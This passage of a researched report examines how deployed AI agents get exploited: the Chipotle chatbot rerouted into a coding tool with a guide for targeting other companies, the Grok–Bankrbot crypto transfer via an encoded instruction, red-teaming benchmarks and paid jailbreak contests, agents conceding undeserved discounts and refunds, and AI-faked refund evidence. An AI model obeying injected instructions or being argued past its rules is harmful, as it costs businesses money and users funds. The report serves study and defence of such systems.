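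In April, however, a Chipotle spokeswoman told CIO that the viral post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. She did not answer when CIO asked what Pepper used instead. CIO also got no reply from the apparent original poster and treated the claim as unconfirmed.

Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer, Maksim Soltan, then worked out how Chipotle's website communicated with Pepper, which let other software use the chatbot directly. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to OpenCode, a free coding program, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed Pepper to block this kind of access, according to Gizmodo. By then, 824 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and dozens had made their own copies. Those numbers indicate interest in the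 project but don't measure how many people wrote code with it.

Chipotle's denial is hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's account. The first screenshot could have been fake even if Pepper could write code, but a chatbot without generative AI could not have powered a coding tool. Gizmodo's account seems more likely because it names two developers who published their work and describes a change that Chipotle made in response, although Gizmodo does not say that it tested the tool. Screenshots warrant caution either way. *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* reports that a viral story about an AI system at McDonald's, which spread in the same way, was invented, and it credits the magazine Fast Company with exposing it.

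If the March claims were true, people could use Pepper for coding for about three months. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes a statement on the project's page in early June that the chatbot was still live. Chipotle seems to have acted only when somebody turned a joke into a tool that anyone could install, or its first fix did not last.

Dezendorf also tried to get others to copy him. His page gave step-by-step instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots, and Gizmodo names Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia as examples. Downes also names Nordstrom and IKEA as targets. Gizmodo does not report a working version for any of them.

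### What free computing costs a company

AI developers usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. Nik Kale, a security specialist, told CIO that an ordinary question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a simple request for code uses more than 2,000 and costs about ten times as much. Suppose 100 customers contact the lamp shop's agent and five of them ask for code. At that ratio, the shop pays 45% more than if all 100 had asked ordinary questions, and the five coding requests account for about a third of the bill.

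This agrees with an estimate by Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that misuse in 5–8% of conversations could take up a quarter or more of a company's spending on its model. But neither he nor Kale measured how common misuse is. Nader Henein of Gartner doubted the misuse would matter much, because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models.

Each user also gains little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer is worth two cents, so a user would need 50 of them to gain a dollar. Justin St-Maurice, an adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, asked why people would bother when they could use ChatGPT for free. Kale replied that free services limit complex requests, while many support chatbots have no limits. Dezendorf similarly said his project was popular because many people could not afford the AI tools they wanted. A heavy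 user could therefore realistically hope to save the price of a coding subscription, which starts at $20 a month for Anthropic's Claude Code.

Like a jailbreak, free code needs no order or cash-out, which may explain why this kind of exploit also spread in public.

### What lawyers made of ChipotlAI Max

Some people online thought the project might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought that merely using the chatbot was very unlikely to break this law, because Chipotle offers Pepper to the public for free. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in privacy and cybercrime, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password or broken in. He compared the users to shoppers who take too many free samples.

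Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, which forbid people from altering its services except as needed for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, thought a tool that reroutes a support chatbot into a coding program would fall outside that exception. But she added that Chipotle would struggle to quantify its losses, because the service is public and the misuse barely affects its costs.

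Lev-Aritz saw more danger in the instructions for copying the project, because inviting others to target more companies created evidence of intent that could support a case under the hacking law. Each new target would also have a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that what he had done was "definitely not legal". Lev-Aritz's argument would apply at least as strongly to somebody who sold such instructions, so a seller of exploits could face more legal risk than a customer who uses one once.

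### The Grok and Bankr transfer

The largest of these exploits involved cryptocurrency. Bankr, a trading platform, runs an AI agent called Bankrbot that buys, sells and sends cryptocurrency when users ask it to in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and one of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok answers people publicly on X, so anyone who could get it to post a payment instruction might be able to spend the cryptocurrency in Grok's wallet.

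On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger, and the public transaction record confirms the transfer. Estimates of its value vary with the price used. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values it at nearly $174,000 at the time, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

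The events before the transfer are less certain because the attacker deleted the original message. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed them from other posts on X. The attacker apparently sent Grok a coded instruction. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English with a payment command addressed to Bankrbot, which carried it out. A membership token in Grok's wallet seems to have unlocked wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto says that the attacker gave Grok this token as part of the plan, whereas CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it there.

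Grok may not have broken any rule, since decoding a message is ordinary work for a chatbot. The more serious flaw was in Bankr's software, which treated a public reply from Grok as an order from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate notes that a spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the payment even after Grok posted the command.

The attacker sold the DRB quickly and deleted the X account within minutes of the transfer. Bankr's founder later said that 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing DRB holders disputed his version of events, saying that the attacker offered to return the money only after members identified him. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. At BeInCrypto's valuation, the disputed 20% was worth about $35,000.

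Bankr had already blocked this route once. In March 2025, Grok issued 17 cryptocurrencies through Bankrbot, one of which reached a market value of $30 million. Bankr's developers then cut Grok off, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies, but that his team lost this protection when it rewrote the software. An update can therefore reopen a patched exploit, so old methods may be worth trying again after one.

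After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block and gave users a setting that stops replies on X from triggering payments. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that attackers also got into 14 Bankr wallets in May. Bankr was still investigating that breach when it promised to reimburse the owners, so the breach is not evidence that anyone copied the first attack.

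### Lobstar Wilde, a probable error

The Lobstar Wilde incident was probably an accident, although people sometimes list it alongside the Grok theft. Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it $50,000 to spend, and strangers had created a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR in its name and given the agent 5% of the supply. Lobstar Wilde belonged to one person and did not serve a company's customers, so it was not a deployed agent in the sense used here.

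In February 2026, somebody on X asked the AI agent Lobstar Wilde for about $320, saying it was for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, worth about $442,000 on paper. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says that observers blamed a misplaced decimal point or a confusing interface. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (pashpashpash), gives a more detailed explanation. A crash had wiped the agent's memory of the coins it already owned. It bought about $300 worth for the stranger, then checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

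Pash had a reason to tell a good story, because the publicity raised the price of LOBSTAR and brought fees into the agent's wallet. But his explanation fits the size of the payment. The stranger had asked for $320, and nothing in either account suggests he knew how to get more. If he invented the uncle, he lied to get a few hundred dollars and received the rest of the payment by luck.

The recipient sold part of the coins for about $40,000, or 9% of the paper value of all he had received. Paper value is the number of coins multiplied by the latest price, but selling a twentieth of the entire supply is likely to lower the price before the sale is finished. The attacker in the Grok theft may likewise have received well below $174,000 for the DRB. Neither BeInCrypto nor CryptoSlate reports the amount.

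### Evidence of a market in agent exploits

None of the reports on these cases documents anyone selling an exploit for a named company's agent. The closest thing to a listing is Dezendorf's guide, which named several companies but was free. None of the cases involves a support agent that paid out a refund it should have refused, although refund services would find that kind of exploit easiest to sell.

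This is weak evidence that no such trade exists, because most of these cases became public for reasons that would not apply to a trade. Bakke and Dezendorf wanted an audience, the British shop owner wanted legal advice, and the Grok transfer appeared on a public ledger. If a false claim fooled the lamp shop's agent, the shop's records would show an ordinary refund. A refund service could already be exploiting agents in this way without telling its clients.

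The cases provide direct evidence that people shared exploits for free. Within about three months, people moved from posting examples of Pepper writing code to publishing a tool and a guide to other companies' chatbots. This resembles how jailbreaks first spread. The Grok attacker behaved more like someone with money at stake. He used the exploit himself, deleted the message and tried to disappear.

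## How agents fare in tests and paid contests

Reports of real incidents leave out failed attempts to exploit an agent. Tests and contests count failures too, so they can produce a success rate. The published rates range from under 1% to over 80%. They vary partly because some models are weaker than others, but also because researchers gave attackers different amounts of time and information and defined success differently.

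### One message to ten kinds of business

Zhang's 100 profit-seeking attacks cover ten kinds of customer service. Five models each wrote one reply to every attack, and two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the agent had gone along with the attack.

Attacks on the airline agent succeeded about 56% of the time and attacks on the hotel agent 28%. The rates for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%, and those for the housing, healthcare and second-hand agents were 2–6%. Success rates varied less by model than by business. After adjusting for the business and the judge, Zhang estimated rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be harder to exploit.

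The agents in this test had no tools, so they could not move money, and a promise alone counted as a success. Even the British shop's worthless discount code would have counted. The test also stopped after one reply, which could make an agent look safer than it is, since a real customer can keep arguing.

The scoring also has problems. Both judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the models tested. Claude refused to score some disguised attacks, and Zhang reports in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand and in another that they were left out. Some rules were also vague. The car dealer's agent had to keep its exceptions "within caps", but its instructions set no caps. Each business faced an average of ten attacks, so the ranking is a rough guide.

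### Customers who keep pushing

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with working tools against an AI system that played the customer and could argue for up to 30 turns. The AI customer read the company's policy, planned a story that would fit the rules, and worked out which facts to hide. For example, a customer whose ticket can't be cancelled might claim to have bought insurance. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

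This customer got a GPT-4o agent to break the airline's rules in 70% of runs. A customer who simply asked succeeded in 42.5%, and one who used "Do Anything Now", the kind of jailbreak that spread on Reddit in 2023, succeeded in 35%. Collections of chatbot jailbreaks may therefore be a poor source of ways to get refunds.

Repeated attempts helped less than the 70% failure rate suggests. If the agent had a 70% chance of failing every task on each run, it would fail 99% of them at least once in four runs. It failed only 17 of the 20 airline tasks at least once, so it seems to have enforced some rules much more reliably than others.

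GPT-4o broke the retail rules in only 3 of 120 runs, but those cases tested whether the agent would act before checking the customer's identity, so they are weak evidence about refunds. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) provides better evidence that the type of business matters. In its simulated complaints, GPT-5 offered airline and hotel customers 4.5 times as much goodwill on average as restaurant and retail customers. Prices probably explain part of this, since a ruined holiday costs more to make up for than a cold pizza.

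The newest test, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests an agent working for a simulated shop, with 33 tools and a set of rules that the customer cannot see. The customer, again played by an AI model, starts with a plausible story and changes tactics after each refusal, perhaps by claiming that another agent has already approved the request. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the rules require. Such a card would be useful for a cash-out.

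The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent failed.

| Agent's model | Customer with no prepared tactics | Persistent customer with a story | The same, after an honest request | Persistent customer, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% | 31% |
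| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% | 37% |

These rates overstate how often the customer would have won, because an agent also fails if it blocks the forbidden request but doesn't complete a permitted alternative that the customer then asks for. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because the 153 attempts in the second column come from 17 scenarios with the names and order details changed.

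Every model failed more often when the customer first made an unrelated honest request in the same conversation, with the average failure rate rising by 17 percentage points. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini the rules again before the attack made almost no difference. Nakash and colleagues had found that reminders helped older models, especially when they included only the relevant rules, but even with reminders the planned attacks succeeded on more than 80% of airline tasks within four tries.

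The code checks in the last column compare each action with the shop's records and block it if it breaks a rule. Security researchers recommend this kind of protection, but it cut the average failure rate only modestly, from 39% to 31%, partly because code working from records misses violations that show up only in the conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried a second AI model that read the whole conversation before each action. It lowered the rate slightly further, to 30%, but interfered with honest requests more often.

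### Agents that don't check the story

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents check what people tell them. The agents were personal assistants with access to a user's money, and the attackers posed as other people, such as a relative who needed a deposit for surgery.

GPT-6 did best of the 11 models on the Chinese-language tasks, but it handed over money or sensitive information in 16.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 35.0%. GPT-6 checked only about 14% of the claims it could have tested with its tools. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 32%, but impostors still succeeded in 75% of its tasks. Checking did not always help, because in the hardest tasks an accomplice confirmed the impostor's lie.

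When the impostor relied on a false story alone, a safety warning in the assistant's instructions cut GPT-5.4's rate from 18.1% to 0.6%. Even with the warning, the rate rose to 45% when the impostor added an injection, text telling the assistant to drop its rules. The same text lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognize.

These rates don't apply directly to a shop's agent, because its job is narrower than a personal assistant's and the shop can require it to look up the order every time. But order records can't settle every claim, and an agent that rarely asks for more evidence would be a good target for a refund service.

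### Contests that pay people to break agents

AI models played the attackers in most of these tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays people to attack agents in public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest with 13 models.

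In Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, players paid in cryptocurrency for each message to an AI agent that controlled a pot of money, and whoever got it to pay out won the pot. The programmer Simon Willison valued the prize at around $45,000.

| | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 | Freysa, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 195 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 | 482 |
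| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | 1 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 | About $45,000 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 | 482 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 | About $45,000 |

Gray Swan's sponsors got working attacks for a few dollars each. That isn't a market price, because many prizes went to people for placing well overall or being the first to break a model, and most successful attacks probably earned nothing extra. The prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests, so practice, status or fun must have motivated many of the participants. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results.

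Direct prompt injection matters most to the lamp shop. In the first contest, it succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect injection. Direct injection's success rate was 4.2% when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action. The second contest tested only indirect injection, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know.

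Attacks often worked on more than one model. Zou and colleagues replayed attacks on other models and found that those that had beaten the most robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, worked on 45% to 58% of the tasks on three Gemini models. In the later contest, some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on several model families. But 95 attacks that beat the open model Qwen failed on every closed model.

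These results favour a seller of exploits more than the earlier test of jailbreaks from online communities, in which only 2% of attempts succeeded. The contest attacks had already worked on at least one agent, and people had written them for agents with tools. The results are the best evidence so far that one method could work at several shops, but the contest's tools were simulated, and a real shop's payment code might have blocked the resulting actions.

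Participants also showed no sign of running out of attacks. In the later contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, though a real company could have patched its agent along the way.

### What happens when each attempt costs money

The price of a message to Freysa rose to $444.36 during the game. With a pot of $45,000, a message at that price was worth sending only if the player had at least about a 1% chance of winning, and it took players 482 messages to win once. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the winner got the agent to misinterpret the function that released the money.

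The organisers later ran two more rounds. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the organisers capped the price at $20 in the second round because the high cost had scared many people away. The two winners collected $12,920 and $20,843. Only 70% of the fees went into the pot, so unless the organisers added their own money, players as a group paid in more than they could win.

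Messages to an ordinary support agent are free, so an attacker can keep trying. The lamp shop can't charge people to complain about a lamp, but it can keep a record of rejected claims and count them against the customer.

### A shop whose customers wanted discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

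In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to get lower prices. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic's safety training did hold up, and Claudius refused requests for dangerous instructions.

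The second phase used newer models and added a second agent to manage Claudius. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so counting only discounts would overstate the improvement. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributed this leniency partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots.

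Weeks with a loss still became rare. Anthropic credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A tool for taking payment before placing an order also reduced the risk that customers wouldn't pay. Employees kept looking for weaknesses, and some tried to buy gold bars, which are easy to resell, below the market price. The employees lost interest after some months. People who exploit other agents for amusement may do the same, but a refund service has a financial reason to continue.

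Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, along with a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Andon Labs' later agents seem harder to fool. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break an agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead and refused requests for firearms and marijuana. But Claudius could already refuse illegal goods, and the article doesn't describe anybody haggling with Vendo over prices. Andon's chief executive said he doubted that humans could run the vending business much better. However, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the company's San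 Francisco store had no customers and was losing money fast, which could happen without any fraud.

Unlike Anthropic's staff and the reporters, most customers are not trying to cause trouble. In a field trial with real shoppers, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) recorded three unauthorised offers by a sales agent built on a leading general-purpose model and none by one trained specially for sales.

### Selling an exploit lawfully

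A *bug bounty* is an offer to pay outsiders who report a security flaw. It gives them a legal way to sell an exploit to a buyer who can test it and has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan on agent software in real use. Reflection and other AI developers are paying for it. The report calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but describes the prize only as large. The bounty covers indirect prompt injection, like the contests Gray Swan has held repeatedly since late 2025, so talking the lamp shop's agent into an undeserved refund would not qualify. The AI developers funding the bounty also have less reason than the shop to care about its £30 loss.

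The shop could offer its own bounty. Suppose someone finds wording that gets a £30 refund each time and expects the shop to notice after ten refunds. They could make £300 by using it alone, at some risk of prosecution, so a lawful £500 should be more attractive. But the shop would be paying £500 to prevent £300 of losses, unless the wording was likely to spread. If 200 customers would otherwise have used it once each, the shop would have lost £6,000, far more than the bounty.

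Bounties therefore compete best with misuse when an exploit earns little per use but is easy to copy, and less well when the finder already has many accounts or clients. Such a finder could also use the exploit first and report it afterwards, collecting both the refunds and the reward. Many people who post exploits for free want an audience, so a contest with a public ranking may suit them better than a private payment.

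A shop that buys one attack wording also remains exposed to others, and the contests suggest there would be many. A bounty makes more sense for a mistake in the refund code, which a programmer can fix for good, than for false claims about cracked lamps.

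## How fraudsters use AI to make false claims cheaper

Falsely claiming that a lamp arrived cracked takes some work. The shop may ask for a photograph, question the story or refuse to pay, and the claimant then has to try again or give up. AI tools reduce the work at each of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from claims decided by human clerks or simple automatic rules, so applying it to deployed agents is partly inference.

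### Which costs fall

Fraudsters who couldn't edit photos used to have to break the product or pay a forger. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* explains that an image generator can now produce a convincing picture of damage from a short request. Similar tools can forge shipping records, or messages that appear to show a merchant approving a refund. This software could take over the simpler work of forgers employed by refund services.

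AI also reduces the effort a fraudster spends on the conversation with the shop. A language model can write a complaint that fits the shop's policy and then answer follow-up questions. In tests of airline and retail agents, AI models playing the customer kept the conversation going for up to 30 turns. With a synthetic voice, a program can try this by phone.

The claimant can then repeat the claim at another shop with very little extra effort, but still needs an order there and an account the shop trusts.

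These savings matter most for small claims. Suppose a £10 claim succeeds half the time, so it is worth £5 on average. Somebody who values their time at £15 an hour would not spend an hour on it, but might spend five minutes, worth £1.25. A refund service with a minimum fee of $30 would cost them more than the claim could recover.

### Faked defects in Chinese online shops

*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* gives the most detailed account of AI-made evidence, based on interviews with 17 merchants and 13 platform workers, one of whom had done both jobs. Interviewees described photos faked with AI to show mould on durians, cracks on the edges of shoes, and a phone case snapped neatly in half. One merchant found that someone had used the same altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. Other claimants did not use AI and instead ripped holes in clothes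 or broke mirrors.

Altered photos are most useful when the buyer can keep the goods. Chinese platforms often allow *refund-only* settlements, in which the buyer gets the money back without returning anything, because sending back a cheap or perishable item would cost more than it is worth. A return would expose many fakes, since the seller could see, for example, that a durian shown as mouldy in the photo had no mould on it.

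Some of these claims never reach a person. A worker who handled complaints for Taobao said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) were "basically directly approved" and counted as an internal loss. A Pinduoduo worker said the platform's chatbot could mistake an AI-generated image for a genuine quality problem. Practice varied, though, and a worker at another platform, Dewu, thought refund-only claims should not generally go through automatically.

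These accounts come closest to showing that deployed agents already pay false refund claims. But interviewees also described chatbots that followed text templates and reacted to keywords, which suggests older software rather than agents built on language models. Claimants didn't always need a fake photo either, since a fruit seller said that a one-sentence complaint without proof could be enough.

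Merchants often refund claims they suspect are fake. Twelve of the 17 said that proving their case took far more effort than the customer spent making the claim. The fruit seller earned about one yuan of profit per order and said that reporting a customer to the market regulator cost too much in labour. If an order sells for 20 yuan, refunding it wipes out the profit on 19 others, but contesting the claim could easily cost more than 20 yuan in labour. Eleven merchants also worried about their reputation or penalties from the platform. One said that a bad review cost more than the profit from selling several items.

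Interviews can show that a type of fraud happens, how it works and why merchants give in to it, but not how common it is. The researchers chose people who had dealt with refund fraud, so the figure of 12 out of 17 does not describe merchants in general, and the paper acknowledges that its sample cannot establish how common the fraud is. Interviewees relied on memory and would have missed the best fakes, while some images they blamed on AI may have been genuine. The paper also suggests that AI is turning isolated cheating into organised fraud, but refund services were well organised before these image generators existed.

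Chinese police have confirmed at least one case of a buyer using AI to fake evidence for a refund. China Daily (2025) reports that a seller in Suzhou refunded 195 yuan (about $28) to a buyer who claimed that six of eight crabs had arrived dead. She then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the buyer's photos and videos. Police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, recovered the money and detained the buyer for eight days. A citrus seller in the same article had less success, because the suspect orders came to less than 1,000 yuan, below the threshold for a fraud case, and the platform said it could not tell whether AI had made the photos. Lu, in the South China Morning Post, describes other sellers who received AI-generated pictures around the Double 11 shopping festival, including one of a rusty electric toothbrush.

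These sums are far smaller than the roughly $1,000 that a refund service typically obtains. That fits the idea that AI mainly makes small claims worth attempting, although small shopkeepers may also be more willing than large retailers to tell reporters about their losses.

### Automated callers

Refund services have traditionally needed a person to make each phone call. Axios' *Deepfakes flood retailers ahead of peak holiday shopping* (2025) reported that one large retailer was receiving more than 1,000 AI-generated calls a day, and that three in ten fraud attempts against major retailers were AI-generated. Both figures came from Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices. Pindrop's *The 23B Fraud Problem in Retail* (2025), a marketing paper from the month before, claims that a top American retailer got a fivefold return from its product.

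Pindrop is in a good position to count these calls because it monitors real ones, but neither figure measures how many refunds the callers won. Pindrop also reports that one retail call in 100 can be fraudulent. At that rate, a retailer with 1,000 fraudulent calls a day would be taking 100,000 calls a day. The retailer may be very large or attract an unusual amount of fraud, or some of the 1,000 AI-generated calls may be honest, since a customer can ask an AI assistant to phone a shop.

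The figure has also grown as others repeated it. PC Matic's *The Grinch is a Bot* turns one retailer's 1,000 calls into a claim that bots phone customer-service lines "thousands of times a day".

Axios heard a recording of a bot call in which the voice was patchy and slightly robotic. The bot asked for a refund on a lost parcel without first saying hello or giving a name, and it did not respond to some of the clerk's questions. But it supplied a genuine order number, a real customer's name and the last four digits of that customer's phone number, and the clerk processed the refund. The customer's details seem to have mattered more than the voice quality. An AI agent that checked only those details against the order record would probably have paid as well.

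Pindrop's chief executive told Axios that the bots were probing companies to find the weakest. If so, the bots are automating what members of refund-fraud channels already do when they ask each other which retailers still pay refunds.

### What members of Dread write about AI

Researchers can also estimate how much fraudsters use AI from what they discuss. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a forum that people reach through Tor, software that hides their location. The study collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written by 50,761 users between February 2018 and January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud.

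To measure AI adoption, researchers searched for 32 terms, such as ChatGPT, deepfake and WormGPT. Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.30% of the total) contained one of these terms, but the monthly number rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Stage | Communities | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
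| Stolen data | Carding, skimmers | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | Fraud, Refunds | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | FakeID, Forgeries | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction of the money | Laundromat | 5 | 0.04% |

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has spread where members share knowledge but has hardly reached the stages where they carry out fraud and launder the proceeds. They suggest that people in the hacking community encounter new tools first and work out how to use them. Posts about carrying out fraud attract few replies, perhaps because members do business in private messages.

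The numbers support the narrower conclusion that the hacking community talks about AI much more than the others. Without the hacking community, the average share of posts mentioning AI falls to 0.14%. At that rate, the banking and laundering communities would have produced about 9 and 15 mentions instead of 3 and 5, so they fell short by only about 6 and 10 posts. The study counts the false-identity communities among the later stages, but they mentioned AI about as often as the communities for fraud methods.

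A keyword search also measures how often people mention AI, which can differ from how often they use it. Someone who fakes a photo of a cracked lamp has no need to name the software, while a post that calls ChatGPT useless counts as a mention. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI is of little use at the later stages, whether fraudsters have not yet adopted it there, or whether they avoid discussing it on a semi-public forum. The data also contain little about refund fraud. The community devoted to it supplied 3,031 posts and comments, less than 1% of the total.

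If an AI method did prove useful, a small number of people could spread it. Users active in three or more stages made up 8.8% of the total but wrote 48.4% of the content. They wrote a median of 15 posts and comments, compared with two for everyone else. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a user must write at least three times to be active in three stages. Still, the typical user outside this group was active for less than a day, so newcomers probably learn much of what they know from a few persistent members.

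### Vendors' accounts of a surge

Companies that sell fraud detection describe a much larger change. Pindrop reports that AI fraud rose by 1,210% in 2025, and by 330% in two months among major retailers and its own customers. Forter, which sells protection against refund abuse, says fake photos are now so good that people can't recognise them. In the opinion column *How AI fraud rings are taking on retail*, Naigeboren (2026) warns that fraud rings are automating scams faster than retailers can detect or stop them.

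Without a starting number, an increase of 1,210% could mean a rise from 10 fraudulent calls to 131, or from 1,000 to 13,100. Pindrop also reports that fraud without AI rose by 195%, so something besides AI was raising the totals, perhaps better detection or a larger pool of customers. AI's share of fraud may also be overstated, because detectors can look for signs of a synthetic voice, whereas a person lying in their own voice sounds like any other caller.

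The Dread study does not refute these accounts, since someone running a calling bot has no reason to post about it. But observers with nothing to sell are more cautious. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told China Daily that AI-generated evidence in refund claims was still rare, though he expected it to spread to more products. Practical Ecommerce names two American retailers that had received such evidence, but its writer had seen no credible data on the extent of the problem in the United States.

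Practical Ecommerce cites an estimate that 9% of American returns in 2025 were fraudulent, which would be about $76 billion. Neither this estimate nor Appriss Retail's for 2024 separates out fraud that used AI. AI-assisted claims are probably increasing, since they are cheap to make and sellers in several markets have seen them, but the only figures on how fast come from a company that profits from alarm about them.

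### Honest customers who use the same tools

AI also helps people with valid claims. WSOC TV's *‘Amazing’: Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026) describes Suuz Martines, who had paid thousands of dollars for treatments at a spa that then closed. The bank behind her voucher rejected her claim for months. ChatGPT suggested terms to use, documents to attach, possible legal grounds and a phone script, and she received an approval letter five days later. The station had also contacted the bank, so the new wording may not be the only reason for the approval.

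A fraudster who gave ChatGPT an invented story could get the same kind of help. Suppose the lamp shop receives 1,000 damage claims, 50 of them false. At first, 40 of the false claims and 10 of the honest ones cite the refund policy in fluent legal language, so 80% of the claims written this way are false. Then another 300 of the honest customers start using chatbots to write their claims in the same style. The shop now receives 350 such claims, of which the same 40, or 11%, are false, so fluent legal language is a much weaker sign of fraud than before.

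For the same reason, repeated wording is weaker evidence of fraud. Near-identical letters from unrelated customers might once have suggested that a single refund service had written them, but now the customers may have used the same chatbot.

Value Added Resource's *eBay Trading Card Sellers Warn Of Rising AI-Driven Refund Scam* notes that many tools for detecting AI images often flag genuine ones. An honest customer who used AI to brighten a dark photo of a cracked lamp might also fail such a check. If the shop's agent treated every sign of AI as evidence of lying, it would turn away customers like Martines and people who use a chatbot because they struggle to write in the shop's language.

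## How companies and police limit exploitation

A shop can make false claims less worthwhile, even though it can't reliably tell them from honest ones. Refund caps limit what someone gains from each use of an exploit, and account checks limit how many times they can use it. Human review can lower the success rate, patches shorten the time an exploit works, and prosecutions and lawsuits add risk. Most of the evidence on these controls comes from fraud against human staff or from other online crimes. The research on patching covers AI models, but not agents that pay refunds.

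### What code outside the model can stop

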